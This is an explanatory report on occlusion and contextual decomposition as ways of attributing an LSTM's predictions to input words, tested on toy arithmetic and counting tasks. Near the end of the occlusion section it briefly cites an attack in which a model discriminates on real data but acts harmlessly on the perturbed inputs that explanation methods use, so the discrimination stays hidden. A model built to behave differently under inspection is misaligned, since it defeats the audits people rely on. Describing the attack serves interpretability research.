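# Occlusion and Contextual Decomposition: How They Explain a Model's Predictions, and Where Toy Tasks Show Them Wrong

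## What an attribution is, and how a toy task can test one

An attribution is a number that measures how much one part of a model's input, such as a word, counted for or against a particular prediction. When a program that sorts film reviews labels a sentence "negative", an attribution method gives each word a score, and a heatmap shows the scores as colours over the text. Occlusion, one such method, removes a word, usually by replacing it with zeros, and takes the change in the output as the word's score. Contextual decomposition (CD), another, splits each of the network's internal values into a part due to the chosen words and a part involving anything else. Both methods give sensible-looking heatmaps on real text. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) tested them on a very small network that subtracts one number from another, and both gave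 wrong scores.

Researchers test attributions on toy tasks because nobody can check whether a heatmap over real text is right. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018), which introduced CD, shows heatmaps for a Yelp review containing the words "used to be my favorite". Four older methods, including occlusion, score "favorite" as negative or neutral, while CD scores "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. CD's version looks right to a human reader, and Murdoch and colleagues support it with a simpler model, a logistic regression that gives "favorite" a very positive weight. But the network they were explaining reads words in order, and "favorite" may well have pushed its output down here, since "used to be my favorite" is more negative than "used to be my". Arras and colleagues also object to this kind of comparison, because a model that ignores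 word order is not a suitable standard for one that can use it.

When a heatmap marks a word as relevant, either the network relied on the word or the method misjudged it, and someone who does not understand the network cannot tell which (Hao, 2020, *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes two qualities that people confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives readers no reason to doubt it.

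### Scores for a model simple enough to check

We treat the model as a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns one number, such as the score for the class "negative". An attribution method takes f and x and returns one score for each number in x, R₁ to Rₙ. A word enters a network as a vector, often of several hundred numbers, and most methods score the word by adding up the scores of those numbers.

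Attributions are fairly uncontroversial for a linear model: each input gets its weight times its value. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), where the output is 6 and the attributions are 1, 2 and 3. At (2, −1, 1), the attributions are 2, −2 and 3, which add up to the output of 3. The negative attribution means that x₂ lowered the output. The weight of x₂ is 2 in both cases, but its attribution changes because an attribution describes one prediction, not the whole model.

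Even here, an input's score depends on the value it is compared with, called the baseline. "Weight times value" compares each input with zero, whereas the formula that Chen and colleagues use compares it with its average. The two agree in their example because the averages are zero. If x₃ had an average of 1, their formula would give it a score of 0 at (1, 1, 1), while weight times value would still give 3.

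This report compares occlusion and CD with two other methods. Gradient times input multiplies each input by the output's derivative with respect to that input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains this product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output score and passes it backward through the network layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it so that the total stays the same. On the linear model, both methods give each input its weight times its value.

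This agreement ends when inputs multiply each other. Take f(x) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂ at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, where the output is 2 + 3 = 5. Setting x₂ to zero reduces the output to 2, a loss of 3, and setting x₁ to zero reduces it to 0, a loss of 5. The losses add up to 8, more than the output, because both include the product term. Gradient times input also gives 5 for x₁ and 3 for x₂.

The Shapley value avoids the double counting. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, and Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. For a model, the inputs are the players. Let them arrive one at a time, credit each with the change in output on its arrival, and average over all possible orders:

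```
φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
```

Here S is the set of inputs added before input i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present and the rest are at their baseline. With two inputs there are two orders. If x₁ is added first, the output goes from 0 to 2, and adding x₂ raises it to 5, so x₁ gets a credit of 2 and x₂ gets 3. If x₂ is added first, it gets 0, and x₁ then gets 5. The averages are 3.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, which add up to 5. Averaging divides the product term evenly between the two inputs.

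An even split is a convention, but one supported by axioms. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies a short list of them, including that the shares add up to the total and that a player who never changes anything gets zero. Averaging over every order takes a lot of computation, since ten inputs already have 3,628,800 orders. CD uses the same averaging inside the network, where it never has more than four terms to order.

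### The network under test

Murdoch and colleagues designed CD for the LSTM (long short-term memory network), and both Arras and colleagues and Hao ran their tests on it. An LSTM reads a sequence one element at a time and carries two vectors from step to step: a cell state c, which is its memory, and a hidden state h, which is what the memory passes on to the rest of the network. Both start at zero. At step t the network combines the current input x_t with the previous hidden state:

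```
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t−1} + b_i)         input gate
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t−1} + b_f)         forget gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t−1} + b_o)         output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t−1} + b_g)      candidate value
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t              cell state
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                        hidden state
```

The W's, V's and b's are the numbers that training adjusts, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so each entry of a gate is a fraction. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory is kept, from none at 0 to all at 1. The input gate sets how much of the candidate value, which is the new content, is added to the memory. The output gate sets how much of the memory goes into the hidden state. After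 the last element, a final linear layer turns the hidden state into the output, such as one score per class.

Suppose the memory holds 0.8, the forget gate is 0.5, the input gate is 0.9 and the candidate is 0.4. The new memory is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76. With an output gate of 0.5, the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(0.76), or about 0.32. The 0.36 added to the memory is the product of the input gate and the candidate, which both depend on the current word and, through h_{t−1}, on every earlier word. Deciding how much of the 0.36 belongs to the current word is the same problem as with x₁x₂, and it arises at every step of an LSTM.

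Saturation is a second difficulty. Increasing the argument of σ from 0 to 1 raises a gate's value from 0.50 to 0.73, but increasing it from 5 to 6 raises the value only from 0.993 to 0.998. A gate in that flat region can be essential to the answer even though its slope is almost zero, and any method that replaces the curve with something simpler can give wrong attributions there.

LSTMs were a standard building block for language when researchers devised these tests, but they no longer are. According to *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024), LSTMs led in text generation until the transformer arrived in 2017. A transformer relates words to one another directly, through a mechanism called attention, instead of reading them one by one. Transformers have since become the backbone of language models, though some recent models still use gates and recurrence. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill,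 Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of seven billion parameters in which three out of four layers are gated recurrent ones, and *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes such hybrids as challengers to the pure transformer as the default design. Their recurrent layers differ from an LSTM's, so a result about LSTMs has to be tested again before it can be applied to them.

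### What "correct" can mean

To call an attribution wrong, one needs an idea of the right one, and the literature has more than one.

The standard closest to the ordinary meaning of "explanation" is that the scores should match what the model computes. Chen and colleagues call this being true to the model. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from a person's age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. Under this standard, body mass index must score zero, whatever the data look like, because the model never receives it. For inputs the model does use, the standard can leave more than one defensible set of scores. For 2x₁ + x₁x₂, one can defend either 5 and 3 or 3.5 and 1.5, even though the whole formula is known.

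*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines the true importance of a component as the model's output with it minus the output without it. This standard is exact, but it is also the formula for occlusion. An occlusion score that removes the component in the same way is therefore correct by definition, and the only possible error is a bad removal. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that on natural data, whatever replaces the missing part may produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything the model saw in training. They use synthetic data so that they can remove parts cleanly.

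Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, want the scores to describe the world, so they allow an input a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the quantity the model is meant to predict. But a model that works perfectly may use a suppressor variable, an input that carries no information about that quantity on its own but cancels noise in another input. A method that is faithful to such a model gives the suppressor a nonzero score and so violates their condition.

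One variant of the Shapley value estimates absent inputs from their correlations with the present ones. This variant does give body mass index credit in the mortality model, because body mass index correlates with inputs that the model uses. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the scores are for. When Chen and colleagues simulated loan applicants who lower their predicted risk by changing their highest-scoring features, the scores true to the model worked far better. But in a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the variant that follows correlations recovered more of the 40.

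Occlusion and CD are meant to explain a network's prediction, so the fair test of them is the first one, whether their scores are faithful to what the network computes. Haufe and colleagues' objection then applies mainly to what people conclude from the scores. It still matters, because a doctor who reads a heatmap usually wants to know about the patient.

### Toy tasks

On real data, we don't know the correct scores under any of these standards. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a bird species photographed only against trees. Outlining the bird does not give the ground truth, because the classifier may have learned to look for trees. A toy task is a small artificial task whose builder knows in advance which inputs matter.

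In the task of Arras and colleagues, a sequence contains two relevant numbers among irrelevant ones, and the network must output the sum or difference of the relevant two. For the difference 0.9 − 0.6, the ground-truth attribution is 0.9 for the first number, −0.6 for the second, and zero everywhere else. Earlier versions of the task included explicit markers for the two numbers, but Arras and colleagues dropped them, arguing that nobody can say what score a marker should get. Because addition and subtraction are linear, the ground truth does not depend on the disputed question of how to divide credit for a product among its factors, even though the network must compute its answer through gates that multiply.

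Arras and colleagues trained their networks, so they knew the task but had to infer what the networks had learned. *xaitimesynth* (2026), which presents software for building such tests, states the usual inference: if one planted feature is the only information about the answer, and the model is accurate, then the model likely relies on that feature. Arras and colleagues kept only networks with a mean squared error below 0.0001, which almost certainly excludes any network that ignores one of the two numbers. But a network with such a low error could still behave oddly on sequences that never occurred in training, such as those occlusion creates by removing a number.

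Hao avoids having to infer what a network computes by choosing every weight by hand. One such network decides whether a string has more a's than b's. Its memory is a counter. The candidate value is a fixed positive amount for each a and the negative of that amount for each b, and the gates stay open at practically 1. The expected scores for the two letters are therefore roughly equal in size and opposite in sign. The drawback is that a hand-built network may be unlike any produced by training, which is how the networks people use are made. Hao holds the gates open by feeding σ the number 50, far into its flat region, so a method that fails on this network may be failing because of how it was built.

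Arras and colleagues call their task a necessary but not sufficient requirement for trusting a method on harder problems. Their own results show why passing is not sufficient, since occlusion and CD both passed on addition but failed on subtraction. Passing is necessary for the claim that a method gives correct scores for LSTMs in general, because a single failure refutes that claim. But a failure on a toy task does not prove that the method's scores for a given film review are wrong, because the cause of the failure, such as a saturated gate or an input that was never missing during training, may be absent in that case. A toy result is therefore most informative about real text when it identifies a cause that can be checked for there.

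## How occlusion works and what has to be chosen

Occlusion began as a test of image classifiers. A classifier that labels a photograph "dog" may have relied on the dog or on the scene around it. To find out which, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest internal feature responded to text on the car, but covering the wheel affected the output most.

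Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to text. In networks trained to classify words, for example by part of speech, they set single numbers in a word's vector to zero. In networks trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, they erased whole words. Their score is the relative growth of the loss, where the loss is −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct label:

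```
importance = (loss without the word − loss with it) / (loss with it)
```

The paper prints the two losses in the opposite order, but only this order fits the scores it reports. In an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions, "masterpiece" scored 104. A negative score means the network did better without the word. Erasing "revelatory" from the unfavourable review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" gave a score of −0.90, meaning the loss fell by 90%.

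Dividing by the original loss makes these scores very large when the network was already confident. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.90, the word scores about 9.5. An equal drop from 0.60 to 0.51 scores about 0.3.

### The formula, its cost and its total

Most later work uses a plain difference:

```
R_i = f(x) − f(x with x_i replaced)
```

For a classifier there is also a version with probabilities, where f_c is the network's score for class c:

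```
R_i = P_c(x) − P_c(x with x_i replaced),    P_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k)
```

The two versions can give quite different results. With two classes and the second one's score held at 0, a word whose removal lowers f from 6 to 4 lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.982, a difference of 0.016. If removal lowers f from 1 to −1, the difference in f is again 2, but the probability falls by 0.46. With more classes, the probability of one class can also fall because another class's score has risen. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, show this for a photograph of an elephant whose three top classes were all kinds of elephant. The heatmaps for the three class scores looked much alike, since the same features identify any elephant, but the heatmaps for the probabilities differed and showed that the ears distinguished the three classes.

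Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model, but it takes one forward pass for the original input and one more for each element it scores. An LSTM reads the whole sequence on every pass, so the computation needed to score every element grows with the square of the sequence length. A 20-word sentence takes 21 passes of 20 steps each. Gradient times input needs one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the sentence's length.

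For a linear model, occlusion with a zero baseline is exact, because setting xᵢ to zero removes only its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ. With another baseline value x′ᵢ, the score is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and the scores add up to the output at x minus the output at the baseline.

In other models, the scores need not add up to the output. The scores of 5 and 3 for 2x₁ + x₁x₂ add up to more than the output because both inputs get full credit for the product x₁x₂. In terms of the Shapley value, occlusion considers only the orders in which an input is added last, when the other input is already present. The scores can also add up to less than the output, for instance when two inputs duplicate each other.

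*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes occlusion as a Shapley estimate made from a single combination of inputs and calls it unbiased when the occluded part is independent of the rest. The same function is a counterexample. Even if x₁ and x₂ are independent in the data, they interact in the model, so occlusion with a zero baseline gives 5 and 3, while the Shapley values are 3.5 and 1.5.

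It is not obvious that the inputs' scores for a class should add up to the model's output for that class. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) propose instead that each input's scores should add up to zero across all classes. The probability version of occlusion meets this requirement, because the probabilities sum to 1 both before and after the replacement. No method can meet both requirements when the outputs are probabilities, because the total over all inputs and classes would have to be 1 under the first and 0 under the second.

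### What replaces the missing input

The formula does not define "replaced". Ideally, we would know what the model predicts when an input is unknown. Zintgraf and colleagues list three ways to find out, taken from Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008): marking the input as unknown, which few classifiers allow; retraining the model without it; or averaging the prediction over the values the input might have had.

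Retraining a model without a feature takes a lot of compute, and it tests whether the task needs the feature rather than whether the original model used it. When Li and colleagues found that one dimension of a set of word vectors dominated almost every task, they removed it and retrained, and another dimension became dominant. Removing that one too did not reduce performance. So the tasks did not need the two dimensions, although the original networks had certainly used them.

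That leaves substitution, and the substitute can decide the answer. Suppose a model computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² and ignores x₂. In the data, x₁ is 1 or 3 equally often, and x₂ always equals x₁. At (3, 3) the output is 9, and the score of x₁ depends on what takes its place:

| Replacement for x₁ | Output afterwards | Score of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 9 |
| The mean, 2 | 4 | 5 |
| A random value from the data | 5 on average | 4 |
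| A random value from the data, given that x₂ = 3 | 9 | 0 |

All of these numbers are calculated correctly, but they compare the prediction with different alternatives. In images, zero usually means black, so a black object hardly changes when zeros replace it and gets a low score even if the classifier depends on it. The mean of a large photo collection is roughly a uniform grey, which is close to what Zeiler and Fergus used. Other researchers blur the region, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions a variant by Zhou and colleagues that fills the patch with random pixel values.

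In text, a word can be occluded by replacing its vector with zeros, but a vector of zeros generally corresponds to no word. Deleting the word shortens the sentence and puts the words on either side of it next to each other. Arras and colleagues chose zeroing over deletion because deletion had done worse in an earlier experiment on grammatical agreement. Another option is to replace the word with the special token that many language systems use for unknown words.

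The size of the removed piece also matters. Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised to find that removing a single pixel had any effect on an image classifier. But the signs of single-pixel scores were hard to interpret, so they preferred 10-by-10-pixel patches. Much larger patches blurred the heatmap.

### Should the replacement fit the rest of the input?

The last two rows of the table represent a long-running dispute. Both average over possible values of the missing input, but they weight those values differently:

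```
unconditional:   Σ over values v of   p(v) · f(x with x_i = v)
conditional:     Σ over values v of   p(v | the other inputs) · f(x with x_i = v)
```

Zintgraf and colleagues favour conditional sampling. A pixel depends heavily on its neighbours, so they drew each patch from a distribution conditioned on a slightly larger patch around it. Their heatmaps concentrated more on the object, whereas unconditional sampling gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. The sampling made the method slow. With ten samples per patch, one image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network.

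As they acknowledge, a pixel now scores highly only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. The second condition depends on the photographs rather than on the network. In the table, this condition gives x₁ a score of 0, although the output depends only on x₁.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for unconditional replacement. They distinguish the real features of an object from the numbers fed into the program. The real features influence one another, possibly in unknown ways, but within the program the inputs only cause the output, so one can change an input while leaving the others alone. Conditioning the replacement on the other inputs would reintroduce the correlations between the real features.

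Their example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both inputs are 0 or 1 and always equal. At (1, 1), Shapley values with conditional replacement give ¼ to each input, even though the model ignores x₂. With unconditional replacement, x₁ gets ½ and x₂ gets 0. Plain occlusion never credits x₂, since changing x₂ alone never changes the output. With conditional replacement, however, occlusion also gives 0 to x₁, the only input the model uses.

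Sarpong and Commey report the opposing argument from Aas, Jullum and Løland, which is that unconditional replacement evaluates the model at points that never occur in the data, such as x₁ = 1 together with x₂ = 3. *Null importance* (2026) observes that differences between definitions of importance often matter more than differences between the algorithms that estimate them, and it does not look for one correct definition. For scores meant to be faithful to the network, Janzing and colleagues seem to have the better definition, although it requires feeding the network combinations that may never have appeared in its training data.

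### The out-of-distribution objection

Training shapes a network's behaviour on inputs like the training data, but its behaviour on other inputs is a by-product and can be strange. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite a classifier of handwritten digits that was 91% confident about an image of pure noise. So when removing part of an input lowers the output, the network may have lost evidence, or it may be reacting to how unusual the remaining input is.

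Harbecke and Alt give the example of a sentiment classifier that labels ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly rates "It's a masterpiece." as positive, but deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a .", which it rates as negative. If the probability of "positive" is 0.99 for the full sentence and 0.10 for any ungrammatical one, then every word whose removal makes the sentence ungrammatical scores 0.89, and "a" looks as important as "masterpiece". The classifier rates "It's a failure." as negative with or without "failure", so that word scores about zero even though it expresses the sentiment. The same objection applies to the common practice of grading explanations by deleting their top-scoring words.

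One remedy is to discount predictions on unnatural inputs. Qiu and colleagues multiply the predicted probability for each altered image by an "inlier score", which is 1 if the image resembles the training data as much as the original does and 0 if it resembles the training data no more than a fully greyed-out image does. This corrects a network that is overconfident about strange images. But it can only lower a probability, so it would not help with "It's a .", where the probability of "positive" is already too low.

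### Resampling a word with a language model

Harbecke and Alt's own remedy is to avoid broken sentences altogether. Their method, OLM (occlusion and language modelling), hides a word and asks a language model what could stand in its place. It then averages the classifier's output over the suggestions:

```
R_i = f_c(x) − Σ over words w of   p_LM(w | the other words) · f_c(x with word i = w)
```

The language model in their experiments was BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, and they drew 100 suggestions from it for each position. The classifiers were versions of RoBERTa, a related transformer.

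The classifier correctly called the test sentence "forced , familiar and thoroughly condescending ." negative. Deleting "forced" or replacing it with the unknown-word token made little difference, but OLM gave the word a high score. BERT's most frequent replacement, "familiar", came up nine times out of 100 and left the probability of negative at 1. But "warm" came up four times and reduced that probability to 0.0007, and "nice", "perfect" and "wonderful" had similar effects. The average probability of negative over the 43 draws the paper lists is about 0.55. The original probability was close to 1, so on those draws alone "forced" would score roughly 0.45.

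Whether this is a better score for "forced" is debatable. Deleting the word shows that the rest of the sentence is enough for a negative verdict. The OLM score comes largely from what "warm" and "nice" add, so it measures how "forced" compares with other words that might have been there. Qiu and colleagues have a similar doubt about software that fills in the missing part of an image, since it replaces a feature with something invented instead of removing it. OLM is also a form of conditional replacement and has the same weakness. If the context makes a word nearly certain, the language model will put the same word back, and the score will be near zero even if the classifier depends on that word.

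The choice of replacement affects the scores. Harbecke and Alt compared OLM's scores with those from deletion on three tasks. The average correlation was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The methods disagree, but without a ground truth we cannot tell which one is right. Harbecke and Alt also concede that a language model sometimes suggests words that are ungrammatical or make no sense for the task. Arras and colleagues excluded methods that rely on sampling or on training data, so their result for occlusion on the subtraction task applies to zeroed inputs, not to OLM.

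### Does an unnatural input still reveal the model?

A defender of plain occlusion can reply that the network does compute f on the altered input. If the classifier rates "It's a ." as negative, that is a fact about the classifier, and a useful one for anyone whose users make typing errors. Janzing and colleagues' view of inputs as causes supports this reply, since an experiment on a machine can go outside the machine's usual operating conditions.

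Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, accept that it is legitimate to ask how a model behaves over its whole input space, which is what methods that create artificial inputs examine. But they think this has limited practical use, because most people want to understand the model on the kind of data it was built for. They define an attribution as valid only if the data distribution supports it, which rules out artificial inputs entirely.

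Their own method shows the drawback of this strictness. It uses only existing predictions, and scores a feature by how typical its value is of cases in the predicted class, compared with cases in the other classes. A method that never changes an input cannot distinguish the input a model uses from an exact copy of it. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₂ is always identical to x₁, their method must give both inputs the same score because their columns of data are the same.

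The reply therefore succeeds in defending the experiment, but it gives less support to the usual reading of the result, that the word counted this much towards this prediction. In the "masterpiece" example, occlusion uncovers a real pattern in how the classifier treats broken sentences, but the heatmap presents it as a fact about the word "a". Such a mismatch can even be deliberate. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on real data but behaves harmlessly on the artificial inputs that two popular explanation methods create, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination. A simple precaution is to repeat the occlusion with several replacements. If a word scores highly when zeroed, deleted and resampled, the oddness of any one replacement is less likely to be the cause.

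### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey trace many of the known failures of attribution methods to choices that studies leave unstated. They also argue that when two methods disagree about a prediction, the disagreement is informative about the model only if both made the same choices. Otherwise it may only reflect the difference in choices, like the 9 and the 4 in the table above. They propose that every study using such scores should report ten things:

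1. the model, how it was trained, and which output number the scores explain;
2. what counts as one feature (a pixel, a word, a phrase), and any processing of the scores before display;
3. the baseline, or the distribution that supplies it;
4. what it means for a feature to be absent, including how replacements are drawn;
5. which combinations of features the method tries, or which path it follows from baseline to input;
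6. which axioms the method satisfies and which it does not;
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty that results;
8. whether the scores change when the model's weights or its training labels are randomised;
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. the known failures that are likely in the setting at hand.

Sarpong and Commey offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Reporting a choice does not make it a good one, so a study could complete all ten items and still give "a" the same rank as "masterpiece". For methods that alter the input, they regard items 1, 2, 4 and 5 as usually necessary for the score to have a definite meaning. In the arithmetic test of Arras and colleagues, the output is the predicted sum or difference, a feature is the whole input vector at one step, absence means setting that vector to zero, and the method removes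 one vector at a time.

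## How contextual decomposition works

Contextual decomposition (CD) leaves the sentence unchanged, whereas occlusion has to replace the word it removes, and the choice of replacement can determine the score. Murdoch and colleagues run the LSTM on the original words and compute, at each step, how much of each internal value comes only from a chosen phrase, which can be one word or several consecutive words.

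CD splits both the hidden state and the cell state into a relevant part β and a remaining part γ:

```
h_t = β_t + γ_t              hidden state
c_t = β^c_t + γ^c_t          cell state
```

β holds what the phrase contributes by itself. γ holds everything else, including the joint effects of the phrase and other words. All four parts start at zero. After the last word, the output layer multiplies the hidden state by a weight vector w for each class, and the phrase's score for that class is w · β_T, where T is the last step. A word gets its score directly, so there is no need to add up scores for the hundreds of numbers in its vector.

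Multiplying by a weight matrix keeps the two parts separate, since W(β + γ) = Wβ + Wγ. The functions σ and tanh mix the parts, as do the products of gates and signals, so CD has a rule for splitting the result of each.

### Dividing a curve among its terms

In the input gate, σ acts on a sum of four terms: W_i x_t from the current word, V_i β_{t−1} from earlier words of the phrase, V_i γ_{t−1} from everything else, and the bias b_i, which is the same for every input. To split the gate's value, we need one contribution per term, and the contributions must add up to that value. Murdoch and colleagues call this linearisation and write L(y) for the contribution of a term y.

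The terms have no natural order, so CD gives each its Shapley value, with a missing term counting as zero. For tanh with two terms, this is:

```
L(y1) = ½ [tanh(y1) + tanh(y1 + y2) − tanh(y2)]
```

If y1 = 1 and y2 = 3, adding y1 first raises tanh from 0 to 0.762. Adding it second raises tanh only from 0.995 to 0.999, because the curve is already almost flat. The contribution of y1 is the average of these two changes, 0.383. The contribution of y2 is 0.616, and the two sum to tanh(4) = 0.999.

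This is the Shapley value of a term inside one function, not of a word in the sentence.

The bias gets special treatment. Murdoch and colleagues saw better results when they used only the orders in which the bias comes first, and they give no other reason for the restriction. For a gate with a phrase term p, an outside term q and a bias b, it leads to these contributions, the second of which Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, write out in full:

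```
L(b) = σ(b)
L(p) = ½ [σ(p + b) − σ(b)] + ½ [σ(p + q + b) − σ(q + b)]
```

L(q) is L(p) with p and q swapped. The bias's share is the whole of σ(b), not just the change from σ(0), because σ(0) is ½ and the changes alone would add up to ½ less than the gate's value.

### Multiplying out the products

The LSTM updates its memory with two products: the forget gate times the old memory, and the input gate times the candidate value. With each factor now written as a sum, CD multiplies out and places every resulting term in β or γ. The current word counts as part of the phrase if it belongs to the phrase, and as an outside word if not. Each gate then has three contributions, and the two products yield 6 + 9 = 15 terms:

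| Part of the gate | Old memory: phrase | Old memory: rest | Candidate: phrase | Candidate: outside | Candidate: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | β | γ | β | γ | β |
| Outside words | γ | γ | γ | γ | γ |
| Bias | β | γ | β | γ | γ |

The most important rule is that any product involving something outside the phrase goes to γ. Biases don't count as outside the phrase, so the product of a phrase term and a bias goes to β. A product of two biases goes to γ because it doesn't involve the phrase. Only five of the 15 terms end up in β.

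The last operation of the step is h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t). CD divides tanh(c_t) between β^c and γ^c with the two-term formula, then multiplies both shares by the whole output gate. This breaks the rule, because the output gate also depends on words outside the phrase, yet CD still credits the phrase with the product of its share and the gate. Murdoch and colleagues say only that splitting the output gate did not improve their results.

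### One gate in numbers

Suppose an input gate has a bias of −3, which alone would keep it nearly shut, and the words outside the phrase add 6. The gate's value is then σ(3) = 0.953. The phrase supplies a candidate value of 0.8 and has no effect on the gate. The product, 0.953 × 0.8 = 0.762, goes into the memory.

CD first divides the gate. The bias gets σ(−3) = 0.047 and the outside words get the remaining 0.905. Then it multiplies out:

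```
bias × phrase        0.047 × 0.8 = 0.038   → β
outside × phrase     0.905 × 0.8 = 0.724   → γ
```

The phrase therefore gets about 5% of a quantity that would not exist without it. Zeroing the signal would remove all 0.762.

Someone might reasonably want either number. The 0.038 is what the phrase would have put into the memory if no other word had opened the gate. It suits a researcher who studies how a network combines words and wants to separate what "favorite" contributes from what "used to be" does to it. The 0.762 suits someone who wants to know where the information in the memory came from, because the 0.8 came from the phrase, even though whether it got in depended on the outside words. In the arithmetic task of Arras and colleagues, the expected score of a relevant number is plus or minus the number itself, whatever opened the gates, so an answer like 0.038 would count as an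 error there.

We can also choose the outside words as the phrase and ask for their score. CD gives them nothing, because the signal they let through comes from elsewhere. Occlusion gives them 0.724, since without them the gate falls to 0.047. With the Shapley value of the two groups of words added, the comparison looks like this:

| Method | Words supplying the signal | Words opening the gate | Sum |
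|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Occlusion with zeros | 0.762 | 0.724 | 1.486 |
| Shapley value | 0.400 | 0.362 | 0.762 |

In this example, CD scores each group by the change it makes when added first, occlusion scores it by the change it makes when added last, and the Shapley value is the average of the two. So although CD uses Shapley averaging within each nonlinear function, its rule for products can still move the final score far from the Shapley value.

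### What adds up and what does not

Contextual decomposition assigns every contribution to either β or γ. So for any one phrase, β + γ equals the hidden state at every step, and w · β_T + w · γ_T equals the network's output, apart from any bias in the output layer.

The β scores of separate words need not add up to the output. In the table they add up to 0.038 out of 0.762. The missing 0.724 is a joint effect of two groups of words. It goes into γ when the phrase contains only one group and into β when the phrase contains both, which brings β to 0.762. Arras and colleagues list the network's output as the total that CD's scores redistribute. That is true of β and γ for a single phrase, but not of the scores in a heatmap, where each word is treated as a separate phrase. Even when the phrase is the whole sentence, β can miss part of the output, because products of two biases stay in γ.

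To measure what the negation does in "isn't very interesting", Murdoch and colleagues take the score of the full phrase and subtract the scores of the negation and of the words it negates, which leaves the interaction between them. Jin and colleagues go further and require phrase scores to be non-additive, because the effect of "not interesting" differs from the sum of the effects of "not" and "interesting".

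This also makes CD hard to classify. Hao defines decomposition-based methods as those whose scores for the inputs and biases add up to the output. Despite its name, CD doesn't meet that definition when it scores words one at a time.

### In what sense CD resembles perturbation

CD never feeds the network an altered sentence such as "It's a ." But its formulas evaluate σ and tanh with terms left out. The 0.047 in the worked example is the value the gate would have had without the outside words, and the trained network may never have produced such a value at that point in a sentence. CD therefore represents absence by setting the omitted terms to zero inside the network, rather than by changing the input.

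When occlusion zeroes a word, the memory changes, every later gate responds to the changed memory, and the network can drift far from its normal behaviour. CD avoids this drift because β and γ add up to the true value after each operation, so the next step starts from the real hidden state. However, CD can divide that value incorrectly between β and γ, and the mistake carries over into every later step.

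CD costs about as much as occlusion, because each phrase needs its own pass through the network.

### Choosing which products count

*Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) objects to the rule that assigns every mixed product to γ. In "The boys near the car greet", the form of the verb depends only on "boys", but the words in between determine when the model should use that information. If those words open the gate, CD assigns the product to γ, and "boys" loses the credit.

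Generalised contextual decomposition lets the researcher decide which of the 15 terms belong in β. In its main setting, the phrase gets credit for its own signal even if outside words opened the gate, but it gets no credit for opening a gate to a signal from outside words. This asymmetry comes from a version of LRP that passes all relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The main setting also assigns the product of two biases to the phrase while the network is reading the phrase.

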